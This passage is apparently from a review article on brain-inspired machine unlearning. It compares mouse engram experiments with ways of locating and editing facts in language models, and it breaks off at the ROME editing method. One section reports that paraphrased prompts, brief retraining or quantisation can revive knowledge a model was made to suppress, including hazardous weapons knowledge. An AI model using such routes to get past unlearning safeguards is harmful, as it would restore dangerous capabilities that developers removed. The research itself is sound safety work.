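# Brain-inspired approaches to locating and suppressing specific knowledge in neural networks

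## Stored knowledge in brains and in networks

Brain-inspired unlearning is machine learning research that uses ideas from the neuroscience of memory to find one piece of knowledge in an artificial neural network and weaken, block or remove it. It draws on studies of the engram, the lasting physical change in a brain that stores a particular memory. In mice, experimenters can label the cells that hold one such memory, silence them and sometimes bring the memory back. The owner of an artificial network can read and rewrite every number in it, which should make the work easier than in a brain. It is still hard, mainly because many pieces of knowledge share the same numbers. Memories in a brain also share connections, which causes a similar difficulty.

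### Weights, activations and training

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy. Each unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The result is the unit's activation. A large language model has billions of weights, which hold what it has learned. Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations last only while the network processes one input.

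Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe how training usually sets a network's weights. Every weight starts at a random value. The algorithm runs an example through the network and computes a loss, which measures how far the prediction was from the right answer. It then computes the gradient, which shows how much the loss would change if any one weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A constant called the learning rate sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and training a large model takes many of these steps.

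Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers with two parts each. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then works on each position separately. Research on locating knowledge often looks at the MLP, because it has a convenient reading as a memory. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives its output, leaving out constant terms, as

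y = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the input and each i is one MLP neuron. The neuron's incoming weights form its key, kᵢ, and the product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches that key. The nonlinear function σ turns the match into an activation. The outgoing weights form the neuron's value, vᵢ, which it adds to the output in proportion to the activation. One can imagine a neuron whose key matches text about the Eiffel Tower and whose value makes "Paris" a likelier next word.

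### Synapses and inhibition

The brain's closest counterpart to a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. An impulse arriving at the synapse releases transmitter molecules into a narrow gap, and these activate receptors on the far side. *Coupled feedback loops maintain synaptic long-term potentiation* explains that the synapse's strength depends on how much transmitter is released and on the number and sensitivity of the receptors.

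Experience changes that strength. Hagena and Manahan-Vaughan (2024), in *Interplay of hippocampal long-term potentiation and long-term depression in enabling memory representations*, define long-term potentiation (LTP) as a persistent strengthening confined to the stimulated input, and long-term depression (LTD) as the corresponding weakening. The hippocampus matters for memories of places and events. In freely moving rats, stimulating it at 100 to 400 pulses a second can produce LTP, while about 900 pulses at one a second produce LTD that lasts more than a day. They propose that LTP records a place and LTD revises that record, adding the detail that distinguishes it from similar places, so weakening would be part of storing a memory as well as losing one.

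The idea that synaptic changes store memories is formally still a hypothesis. In *Long-term potentiation*, a review of fifty years of work, Abraham, Bliss and colleagues (2024) find substantial support for it, though researchers still disagree about how much of long-term potentiation happens on the sending side of the synapse and how much on the receiving side.

Inhibition is activity that reduces the firing of other neurons. When learning strengthens a circuit's excitatory connections, inhibition can grow in response and restore the circuit's balance. *Roles and Transcriptional Responses of Inhibitory Neurons in Learning and Memory* suggests that this may help keep a stored memory dormant between recalls. *Cortical control of chandelier cells in neural codes* presents a more specific hypothesis, in which repeated experience builds an inhibitory engram that matches and damps the excitatory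 one. If something like this is right, a brain can quieten a memory without changing the connections that store it.

### What machine unlearning asks for

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data or knowledge no longer affects it. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Most of the early work was motivated by privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers often interpret it as also covering models trained on that data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this interpretation as still debated.

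A second motive is to correct outdated or false information in a model without retraining it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) presents a method that does this by writing a new association directly into one MLP matrix. The remaining motive is safety, because developers want to remove knowledge a model may have learned that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

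*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the formal definition of unlearning, which comes from the privacy case. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, whose influence has to be removed, and R = D \ F the retain set, on which behaviour should stay the same. Because training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), one dataset yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training on R alone, and approximate if the two distributions lie within some agreed tolerance.

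Retraining from scratch on R meets the definition automatically. For models with billions or trillions of weights, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls the cost prohibitive. Most optimisation-based methods therefore adjust the existing model to lower a combined score, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write in essence as

J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r

Here L_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set, L_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the two λ's set the balance. Some methods add a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

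This definition works for a privacy request, where someone can list the records, but it works poorly for hazardous knowledge, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology. Triantafillou and colleagues would use "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples represent. Yoon and colleagues would keep "unlearning" for the former and call the rest suppression, editing or something else. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects what counts as success. A model retrained without the forget set may still answer questions about it correctly because it learned the answers from other data. That can satisfy the formal definition, but it is a failure if the answer is a weapons recipe.

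### Suppression and erasure

Suppression keeps knowledge from appearing in a model's behaviour, whether or not the model still stores it. Erasure removes the stored information, so the model would have to learn it again from an outside source.

A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" is the clearest example of suppression. Its weights have changed, perhaps substantially, but Xu and colleagues warn that a change in the weights does not by itself show that the knowledge was removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks the possible outcomes by how completely the knowledge is removed. At the lowest level, which most gradient-based methods reach, the model no longer produces the material under standard prompts, though its weights may still hold it. Above that, the knowledge is weaker but not gone. At the highest level, neither the outputs nor the internal representations contain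 it, so even an attacker who can inspect the weights cannot find it. Reaching this level in large language models remains an open problem.

A model's answers are a poor guide to whether knowledge has been erased. A model may still store material it no longer produces. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which a paraphrased question, a little further training, or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) brought back supposedly forgotten material. Relearning tests build on this by checking whether brief training restores knowledge faster than it could be learned anew. A correct answer does not show that erasure failed, either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted phone number, which a model retrained without it might still generate from what it has learned about other numbers.

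In brains, too, it is hard to tell whether a forgotten memory has been suppressed or erased. Sha, Nunes and Haller (2024), in *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond*, list five mechanisms of natural forgetting: movement of receptors, instability of the small spines that carry synapses, inhibition, elimination of synapses, and the birth of new neurons. Inhibition resembles suppression and elimination of synapses is much closer to erasure, but an animal that fails to remember looks the same either way. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that there is "no decisive evidence that information, once stored, is ever permanently lost", and attribute most forgetting to failed retrieval. This view is hard to refute, since a better cue might still revive a memory that seems lost. The best evidence for it is the silent engram, which natural cues no longer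 reactivate but artificial stimulation still can. Even silent engrams don't clearly separate suppression from erasure, because *Roles and Transcriptional Responses of Inhibitory Neurons in Learning and Memory* reports that their cells show less of the usual gain in synaptic strength.

### Two facts in one matrix

Even a matrix of four numbers can show why selective removal is difficult. A matrix W can store an association between a cue, represented by a key vector k, and an answer, represented by a value vector v. The association is stored by adding the outer product vkᵀ (every entry of v times every entry of k) to W, and multiplying W by k recalls the answer. Gershman and colleagues read each entry of such a matrix as the strength of one synapse, and adding vkᵀ as Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it fire together. They concede that learning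 in a real brain is more complicated. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* treats the second matrix of a transformer's MLP as the same kind of memory.

Let the cue "capital of France" be k₁ = (1, 0) and its answer, Paris, v₁ = (1, 0). Let "capital of Belgium" be k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and Brussels v₂ = (0, 1). Both keys have length 1. The questions are alike, so the keys overlap: k₁ · k₂ = 0.6. Storing both facts gives

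W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

The France cue returns Wk₁ = (1, 0.6), which is Paris at full strength plus 0.6 of Brussels. The Belgium cue returns (0.6, 1). *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) points out that recall would not mix the stored values in this way if the keys were orthogonal, meaning their overlap was zero.

Someone who knows exactly what the Paris fact added can remove it by subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ, which leaves v₂k₂ᵀ. The Belgium cue then returns (0, 1), which is Brussels at full strength without the stray Paris component. The France cue no longer retrieves Paris, but it still returns (0, 0.6), the Brussels component that was already mixed in with the correct answer.

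Someone who does not know that contribution can instead block the cue by using W(I − k₁k₁ᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and the factor in parentheses removes the part of any input that points along k₁. The France cue now returns (0, 0). But the Belgium cue also loses its part along k₁ and returns (0, 0.64), so recall of Brussels drops from 1 to 0.64. The loss of 0.36 is the square of the overlap.

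Expanding the product gives W(I − k₁k₁ᵀ) = W − (Wk₁)k₁ᵀ, which shows where the damage comes from. Blocking subtracts everything the France cue evokes, (1, 0.6), although the fact itself contributed only (1, 0). Probing a model from outside reveals what a cue evokes, which equals the fact's own contribution only if the keys are orthogonal. In that case, removing the fact leaves the other memories intact. If the keys overlap, silencing one memory damages its neighbours unless one knows what each memory contributed.

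The filter produces the same outputs whether it is placed in front of W or multiplied into it. Placing it in front of an intact W only suppresses Paris, which returns when the filter is removed. Multiplying it into W and discarding the original matrix erases Paris, along with 36% of Brussels.

According to *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), transformer keys are dense and overlap, so recalling one value mixes in others. The paper contrasts them with the keys of a memory designed by a language model. Those keys have about seven non-zero entries across 3,368 concepts, so they rarely collide.

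### Why gradient descent keeps no record

The contributions are not recoverable from W alone. The same four numbers are also the sum of (1, 0.6)(1, 0)ᵀ and (0, 0.8)(0, 1)ᵀ, two quite different associations. Gradient descent creates this ambiguity on a vast scale. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, show that training leaves a linear layer with weights

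W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

where W₀ is the random start, xₜ the input at step t and eₜ the error signal scaled by the learning rate. Every step adds an outer product, just as in the example, but the network keeps only the running total. Recovering the separate terms would take a log of every input and every error.

Irie and colleagues also prove that such a layer gives the same outputs as a memory that permanently stores every training pair. Gershman and colleagues conclude that linear layers never forget and only lose access to what they learned. This conclusion is stronger than the algebra supports, because the pairs are stored in the equivalent memory, not in the weights, and different training histories can produce the same weights.

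A log of the updates would not solve the problem either, because each update depends on the ones before it. Suppose we train the small matrix from zero, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1. The Paris step adds v₁k₁ᵀ. The Belgium cue now returns 0.6 of Paris, so the Brussels step has to cancel that as well as add Brussels, and its update is (−0.6, 1)k₂ᵀ. Subtracting the Paris step afterwards leaves this correction in place, so the Belgium cue returns (−0.6, 1) instead of the (0, 1) it would return if the matrix had never stored Paris.

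*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) keeps a log of the weight update from each batch that contains sensitive data, and subtracts those updates on request. The paper reports that this works well when few batches are involved, but that later updates still depend on the removed data and the log takes a lot of storage. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards and train a separate model on each, so that a deletion means retraining one small model. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records. On the ImageNet photograph collection it was only 1.36 times faster, and top-5 accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, though starting from an already trained model can reduce this loss. Both methods must be set up before training, so neither works on a model already trained without them.

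### Biological mechanisms and their network counterparts

Some researchers draw the parallel with the brain explicitly. *Learn to Forget* (2020) bases its method on active forgetting, which is caused by dedicated biological processes rather than passive decay. In the biological account it follows, "forgetting cells" release dopamine that prompts engram cells to remodel. In the algorithm, a generator of "mask gradients" plays the role of the forgetting cells and alters the network's neurons until the memorised samples fade. The paper assumes that active forgetting can eliminate every trace of a memory, which is disputed. The pairings below are functional analogies, and some are closer than others.

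| In the brain | In the network |
|---|---|
| Synaptic strength | Weight |
| Firing of a neuron | Activation of a unit |
| Long-term potentiation | An update that strengthens an association, such as adding vkᵀ |
| Long-term depression | An update that weakens an association, such as subtracting part of vkᵀ |
| Elimination of synapses | Setting weights to zero |
| Inhibition | A contribution that cancels or lowers another |
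| Engram cells | The MLP neurons, weights or directions on which a piece of knowledge depends |
| Lesion, or silencing of cells | Ablation: switching off a component to see what goes missing |
| Silent engram | Knowledge that ordinary prompts no longer elicit but the weights still hold |
| Active forgetting | An unlearning algorithm applied to a trained model |

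## How neuroscientists identify a memory trace

The German biologist Richard Semon coined the word "engram" in 1904, according to *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*. He proposed that an experience physically changes the nervous system, and that a later cue matching only part of the experience can reactivate this change and bring the memory back. Researchers did not find such a change in a brain until much later.

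The psychologist Karl Lashley began looking for the memory trace in the 1920s. He trained rats on tasks such as running a maze for food, and cut out pieces of their cortex (the brain's outer layer) before or after the training. Rats that lost more cortex did worse in the maze, roughly in proportion to the amount lost, but the location of the cut made no difference (Josselyn, 2010, *Continuing the search for the engram*). Lashley concluded that the cortex works as a whole, so performance depends on how much of it remains (mass action), and that any cortical area can substitute for any other in learning (equipotentiality). After thirty years, he wrote that he sometimes felt forced to conclude that learning was impossible.

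Josselyn suspects that Lashley chose the wrong task and perhaps the wrong tissue. Learning a maze is complicated and probably involves many brain regions, some of them outside the cortex. Cutting is also too imprecise to pick out particular cells. Suppose a memory depends on 1,000 cells spread evenly across the cortex. Removing any tenth of the cortex would destroy about 100 of them. The memory loss would then depend on how much tissue was removed, not where, just as Lashley found, even though the memory belongs to particular cells. To find those cells, an experimenter has to select them by what they did during learning.

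### Labelling cells by their activity

Lashley's student Donald Hebb proposed that neurons active during the same event strengthen their connections to one another and form a cell assembly. These neurons may be scattered among many cells unrelated to the event, so researchers mark them using genes such as *c-fos* and *Arc*, which switch on briefly when a neuron is strongly active.

Steve Ramirez and colleagues used *c-fos* in a 2013 experiment on mice, *Creating a false memory in the hippocampus*, which Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories* reproduces with notes. Their method is typical:

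1. The researchers start with mice in which the switch for *c-fos* also drives production of tTA, a protein that can turn on other genes.
2. They inject a virus into the brain region of interest. The virus carries the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a neuron fire under blue light, joined to a fluorescent marker. Only tTA can turn this gene on.
3. The mice eat food containing doxycycline, a drug that blocks tTA, so their neurons make no channelrhodopsin. To begin labelling, the researchers withdraw the drug and put the mouse in a new place. Neurons that respond strongly to the place now make the protein.
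4. The researchers return the drug to the food, which ends the labelling. From the next day they can make the labelled cells fire by sending light through an optical fibre in the brain.

Other genes allow other interventions. Some make a cell vulnerable to a toxin, and others let a drug quieten it for a while.

Researchers can time the light more exactly than the labelling. Oishi, Nomoto and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial association of memory events by optogenetic stimulation*, took mice off doxycycline two days before the experience whose cells they wanted to label. Mice that stayed in their home cages had significantly fewer labelled cells than mice that went through the experience, so most of the labelling reflected the experience. But a window of several days can also label cells that fired for some other reason.

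### The four criteria

A label shows only that a cell was active at a certain time. To argue that the labelled cells hold a memory, researchers test four criteria:

- Specificity: interfering with the cells affects one memory and spares others, and interfering with an equal number of other cells does not affect it.
- Reactivation: the cells that were active during learning become active again at recall, more often than chance would predict.
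- Sufficiency: making the cells fire produces the learned behaviour without any natural cue.
- Necessity: silencing or killing the cells prevents recall.

Guskjolen and Cembrowski's *Engram neurons* (2023) has a similar list, which also includes a lasting physical change in the cells. They add that researchers typically require only two or more of its items, so two papers can report engram cells on quite different evidence.

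Reactivation is the easiest to observe. Josselyn describes work from Mark Mayford's laboratory, which tagged neurons that were active while mice learned to fear something. Some of the tagged neurons in the amygdala, a region important for fear, became active again at recall, and the memory was stronger when more of them did. In the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, Ramirez's team found that two visits to the same place activated substantially overlapping sets of cells, while visits to two different places activated sets that overlapped no more than expected by chance. These results are correlations, so the cells might be active at recall without contributing to it.

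The most important comparison for showing specificity is with an equal number of other cells. In *Engram-specific transcriptome profiling of contextual memory consolidation*, researchers blocked CREB, a protein that helps memories last, in dentate gyrus cells that had been active while mice learned to fear a place. Three days later the mice remembered the place very poorly. Mice with the same block in cells that had been active in a harmless place remembered normally, although both groups had about 37 labelled cells per 0.6 square millimetres of tissue. The harm therefore depended on which cells the block affected. Because the block began soon after learning, the experiment tests how a memory becomes lasting and provides little evidence about how the animal recalls it.

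### Killing or silencing the cells

The best-known test of necessity is *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), led by Jin-Hee Han in Josselyn's laboratory. Mice heard a tone and received a mild foot shock. Afterwards the tone alone made them freeze, and Han's team measured memory by the share of time the mice spent frozen.

Han's team influenced in advance which cells would join the memory, instead of labeling active cells. Neurons with extra CREB are more likely to join a memory, so the team used a virus to deliver extra CREB to some neurons in the lateral amygdala. In earlier work, viruses of this kind had reached roughly 15 to 20% of the neurons there. The same virus carried an enzyme that switched on a receptor for diphtheria toxin. Mice normally have no working receptor for this toxin, so injecting it killed only the cells the virus had reached. Control mice received a virus with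 the enzyme but no CREB, and lost a similar number of amygdala cells at random.

After the toxin, mice that had lost the CREB-rich cells froze little when they heard the tone, whereas the control mice still froze. Tests 2, 5 and 12 days after the injection found no recovery. The team also checked several other explanations:

- Diphtheria toxin blocks protein synthesis, which a memory needs in order to stabilise again after recall. To rule out this effect, the team gave some mice the toxin in their home cages without testing their memory first. These mice lost the memory too.
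- Killing the CREB-rich cells before training did not stop mice from learning.
- If the virus arrived only after training, so that its cells had not taken part in the learning, killing them did no harm.
- When the team retrained the mice that had lost the memory, they froze as much as retrained controls.

This is strong evidence that the cells were necessary and that the loss was specific to what the mice had learned before the toxin. The evidence is weaker for the paper's further suggestion that the memory "was permanently erased". Twelve days of tests with the same tone can rule out a quick recovery, but not a remnant elsewhere in the brain that another cue or artificial stimulation might revive. Equal freezing after retraining shows that the amygdala could still learn, but leaves open whether the mice were starting from nothing, because a remnant might appear only as faster relearning.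 Josselyn writes that the cells probably belonged to a broader fear network.

*The first two decades of CREB-memory research* describes another experiment, in which a team led by Yu Zhou gave CREB-rich amygdala neurons a receptor from fruit flies that quietens a cell when a particular peptide is present. The mice remembered the tone poorly with the peptide, but their memory was normal without it or later returned to normal. A single test during this temporary block could not have distinguished these mice from mice whose cells were dead.

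### Weakening and restoring synapses

Killing a cell destroys all its connections, including any that serve other memories. In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) left the cells alive and changed the strength of one set of synapses in rats. They put a light-sensitive channel into neurons that carry sound information to the lateral amygdala, then flashed light on the ends of these neurons instead of playing a tone. After ten pairings of light and foot shock, the rats pressed a lever for a reward less often while the light was on, which showed that they had learned to fear it. Light and shock at unrelated times had no such effect.

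In slices of amygdala, the team measured the ratio of currents through two types of receptor, which rises when a synapse grows stronger. The ratio was 4.4 in rats that had learned to associate light with shock and 2.1 in rats that had received the two separately. So learning had produced long-term potentiation (LTP) at these synapses.

The researchers then reversed it by delivering 900 flashes at one a second, which causes long-term depression (LTD). A day later, the light no longer affected the rats' lever pressing. Next they delivered five bursts of 100 flashes at 100 a second, which causes LTP, and the fear returned the following day. They then removed and restored the fear a second time in the same 12 rats.

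The strengthening protocol might have created new fear by strengthening random inputs to cells that trigger it. Nabavi and colleagues tested this in two groups of untrained rats, one of four and one of five, and the protocol produced no fear. The same rats then learned to link light and shock, and the weakening protocol removed their fear. This time, the strengthening protocol brought the fear back. The researchers conclude that LTP at these inputs may be necessary for the memory but is not sufficient.

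This control is also evidence against erasure. If the weakening protocol had returned the brain to its untrained state, the strengthening protocol should have failed afterwards, as it did in rats that had never learned. Something from the training must have survived, either in these synapses or elsewhere. In recordings from anaesthetised rats, the weakening protocol lowered the average response in the amygdala to 82% of its starting level, and the strengthening protocol raised it to 118%. If the effect was similar in the trained rats, much of the connection remained even though their fear disappeared.

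*Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* reports that the effect also occurs with a real sound. Weakening these inputs a day after mice learned to fear a tone sharply reduced their freezing to it for up to 14 days. It did not affect their fear of the place where they were trained, and LTP restored the response to the tone.

Nabavi and colleagues also studied extinction, in which an animal hears the tone many times without a shock and gradually stops reacting. Their strengthening protocol did not bring back a fear that the rats had lost this way, so extinction and LTD evidently produce the same behaviour by different means.

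### Shrinking recently enlarged spines

Many synapses sit on spines, tiny protrusions from a neuron's branches that grow when the synapse strengthens. Hayashi-Takagi, Kasai and colleagues (2015) built a probe that collects in recently strengthened spines and shrinks them when exposed to blue light. *Multi-Scale Understanding of NMDA Receptor Function in Schizophrenia* explains how it works. Parts from *Arc* and from a synaptic protein direct the probe to these spines. A plant-derived segment keeps the enzyme Rac1 inactive until the light changes the segment's shape. Rac1 then makes the spine shrink, while neighbouring unlabelled spines keep their size.

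Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues trained mice to stay on a rotating rod and shone light on their motor cortex. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that the light disrupted the new skill immediately or one day after training, but not two days after. The team attributes the difference to which spines carried the probe. After one day, these were spines that had grown through learning, but by the second day they were spines that had grown spontaneously. If so, the second day is a useful control, because the mice received the light and kept the skill.

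The effect was also specific to the task. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* reports that a different skill the mice had learned earlier was unaffected, and that the method cannot undo the shrinkage. This irreversibility makes the method closer to erasure than Nabavi's procedure, though it leaves the cells and their other synapses in place. UNC School of Medicine's *erasing memories of mice with a beam of light* puts the targets at about 100 spines per neuron in 10 to 20% of neurons.

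### Creating and linking memories with light

Ramirez's false-memory experiment tested whether activating the cells that encode a memory is sufficient to recall it. The mice first explored a harmless box, A, while the researchers labelled active cells in the dentate gyrus. The next day, the mice received shocks in a different box, B, while light activated the cells labelled in box A. The mice later froze more than control mice when returned to box A, but not in a third box, C.

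Mice whose virus carried only the fluorescent marker did not acquire the false fear, nor did mice that received no light during the shocks. The main comparison included 11 experimental mice, 12 with the marker alone and 9 without light. When the researchers later switched on the light in a fourth, unfamiliar box, the experimental mice froze about 25% of the time. The artificial memory also interfered with the real one, since these mice froze less than controls in box B.

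The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, possibly because different places activate more of the same cells there than in the dentate gyrus. The sets of cells active in two different boxes overlapped by about 30% in CA1, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus, so light on the CA1 cells for one box also stimulated many of the cells for the other.

CA1 cells can nevertheless help form an artificial link between two memories, as Ohkawa, Inokuchi and colleagues showed in 2015. According to JST (2015), the Japanese agency that supported the work, their mice became familiar with one place and received a shock immediately on entering another. The researchers then used light to activate the CA1 and amygdala cells for both memories together, without any sight, sound or shock. Afterwards the mice froze in the familiar place, although they had never received a shock there.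 Mice that received no light froze little. Like natural associations, the new link depended on protein synthesis and the NMDA receptor, which is involved in many forms of LTP.

Oishi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later linked two events by using light to stimulate cells in a single region, CA3. Cells in CA3 connect heavily to one another, and the same pattern of light strengthened those connections in anaesthetised mice. This strengthening may explain how the link forms, but the recordings and the behavioural results came from different animals.

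### What the experiments leave open

In all of these experiments, researchers can reach only some of the cells involved. A virus doesn't infect every neuron, and the activity label marks only cells that were active enough to switch on the chosen gene. Han's team blocked a memory by killing a minority of amygdala neurons, which shows that those neurons mattered but not that they were the whole engram. Guskjolen and Cembrowski point out that nobody can identify engram cells with certainty before recall, because being active again at recall is part of the definition.

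Engrams also spread across regions and change over time. *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders*, a 2026 review, lists the hippocampus, amygdala, prefrontal cortex and entorhinal cortex among the structures that contribute to memory. Guskjolen and Cembrowski describe how a memory that first depends on the hippocampus can come to depend on the prefrontal cortex over the following weeks, often losing detail. Cells that were necessary on the second day may not be necessary a month later, and the reverse is also possible, so the result of a necessity test depends on when the experimenter runs it.

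Two engrams can also share cells. *Overlapping memory trace indispensable for linking, but not recalling, individual memories* reports that mice needed the small group of shared neurons to link two memories, but not to recall either one. Removing the overlap would therefore leave both memories in place but separate, whereas blocking one cue in a small matrix weakened its neighbour. An experimenter who tested only the individual memories would wrongly conclude that removing the overlap had done no damage.

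Behaviour is an indirect measure of memory. Freezing shows that a mouse is afraid, but it could be afraid without recalling the box or the shock in any detail. Researchers address part of this problem by testing other places, other tasks and active avoidance. Ramirez's mice, for instance, also avoided a chamber after researchers had used light to link it with shocks. The absence of freezing is harder to interpret, because a mouse would fail to freeze whether the engram was silent or erased.

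Knowing which cells carry a memory does not explain how they encode it. Oishi and colleagues, for example, drove their labelled cells with 20 flashes a second, but the experimenters chose that rhythm, so it does not show how the cells represent the memory. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Engrams reconsidered*, a thesis written in an engram laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, makes this problem central to a wider critique. O'Sullivan argues that engrams "have not been clearly identified" despite progress in labelling cells, and that researchers describe biological changes without a theory of what information those changes carry. They also tend to treat a group of cells as if it were a piece of information.

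O'Sullivan sets out four defining features of an engram, drawn from a 2015 review that Josselyn co-wrote. Learning causes a lasting change, the change can become active again, its content stays the same from storage to recall, and it lies dormant in between. These features differ from the four experimental criteria because necessity and sufficiency concern how the cells affect behaviour, and neither tests whether content has been preserved. Specificity comes closest to testing this. Ramirez's mice froze in box A and not in box C, so the labelled cells must have carried something that distinguished the two boxes, but the experiment doesn't show what it was.

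Guskjolen and Cembrowski accept that the usual criteria may be too reductionist, and they call the engram "a hypothetical biological construct, which must exist". They still defend the criteria on practical grounds, because researchers can use them to test claims about particular cells now and can revise the concepts as tools and data improve. In their review, they use "engram" only for the concept itself and for experiments that show the same neurons taking part in both learning and recall.

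This answer is good enough for the causal claims. Han's team did not need to know how the amygdala represents a tone to show that killing certain cells stops a mouse from fearing it. Claims of erasure are harder to support without a theory of content. Someone who could read the neural code could check afterwards that the information was gone. At present researchers can only test for the memory with more cues, stimulation and retraining, and a surviving memory may not show up in any of these tests.

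## Locating knowledge in a trained network

A trained network is much easier to experiment on than a mouse. A researcher can record every activation, change one number, run the same input again and undo the change. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers studying how language models recall facts and skills developed experiments that closely matched the main engram tests. They switched off neurons, restored internal states and moved weights from one model to another.

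*In Search of the Engram in LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) later interpreted two of these methods, ROME and grafting, as searches for engrams, and noted that the original papers do not mention engrams. Researchers started from the engram criteria themselves only later, as with the AI Engram estimator. The early methods are now dated, and the models they used are tiny by current standards, but much unlearning research still follows their reasoning of finding the part of the network that holds the knowledge and then changing it.

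### Switching off knowledge neurons

The closest counterpart of a lesion comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They worked with BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. A prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" tests one fact, and the measure is the probability BERT gives to the right answer, Dublin. Each MLP neuron receives a score for its contribution:

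Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and P is the probability BERT gives the right answer when the researchers fix the activation at a chosen value. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to normal, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total is P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if the researchers lesioned that one neuron by setting its activation to zero.

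Some neurons score highly because they respond to grammar or to particular words. To filter these out, the team used about nine differently worded prompts for each fact and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. The number is small partly because the team adjusted the filter until the average fell between two and five.

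Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace. The neurons were also more active on web text that mentioned both halves of a fact (0.485 on average) than on text that mentioned only the first half (0.019), which resembles the reactivation criterion.

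Dai and colleagues also selected neurons by activity alone, the nearest equivalent of labelling cells with *c-fos*. Silencing those neurons lowered the probability by only 1.5%. They were almost as active on random text as on text about the fact, so their activity was a poor guide to their function. Activity is a better label in the mouse dentate gyrus, where different places activate largely separate sets of cells.

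The results are weaker evidence of necessity than Han's amygdala experiment. A 29% drop leaves most of the probability in place, so the neurons contribute to recall, but the model can often recall the fact without them. The silencing test is also not very independent, because the team had chosen the neurons by the effect of silencing them. Doubling the activations is a more informative test, since the scoring never raised them above normal.

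A method can spare other knowledge without having found the right neurons. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) applied the approach to a model that handles both images and text. Removing the neurons chosen by one earlier method did the least harm to other knowledge, but it also suppressed the target less. Those neurons probably had little to do with any particular piece of knowledge.

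### Restoring one internal state

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* works in the opposite direction. Its method, causal tracing, damages the cue and then looks for an internal state that brings the answer back. The model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and each test takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its internal state at every layer and every token (a word or part of a word).
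2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run with the same noise but put back one saved state, at one layer and one token. The rest of the computation proceeds normally.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much that state matters. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of an MLP at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

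Restoring a state is similar to Ramirez's use of light to activate labelled cells when the mouse had no natural cue. But a restored state is an activation, and memory lies in the weights. The state might only carry the information that the text is about the Space Needle, with later layers retrieving the city. To test this, the researchers restored states while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. This is good evidence that the middle MLPs help turn a subject into an answer, but it is an average over many facts and does not identify the weights that store any one of them.

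ICLR Blogposts describes a different procedure, in which the researchers save the states from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, insert them while the model reads "The Colosseum is located in", and look for the layer at which it answers "Paris". That would test whether a state can carry an answer into an unrelated context, whereas causal tracing tests whether a state can restore the answer when the same prompt has been corrupted.

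### Rewriting one association

The tracing results suggested that a middle-layer MLP stores facts in a linear memory, like the small matrix that held Paris and Brussels. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested this by writing false facts into one MLP weight matrix, W, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

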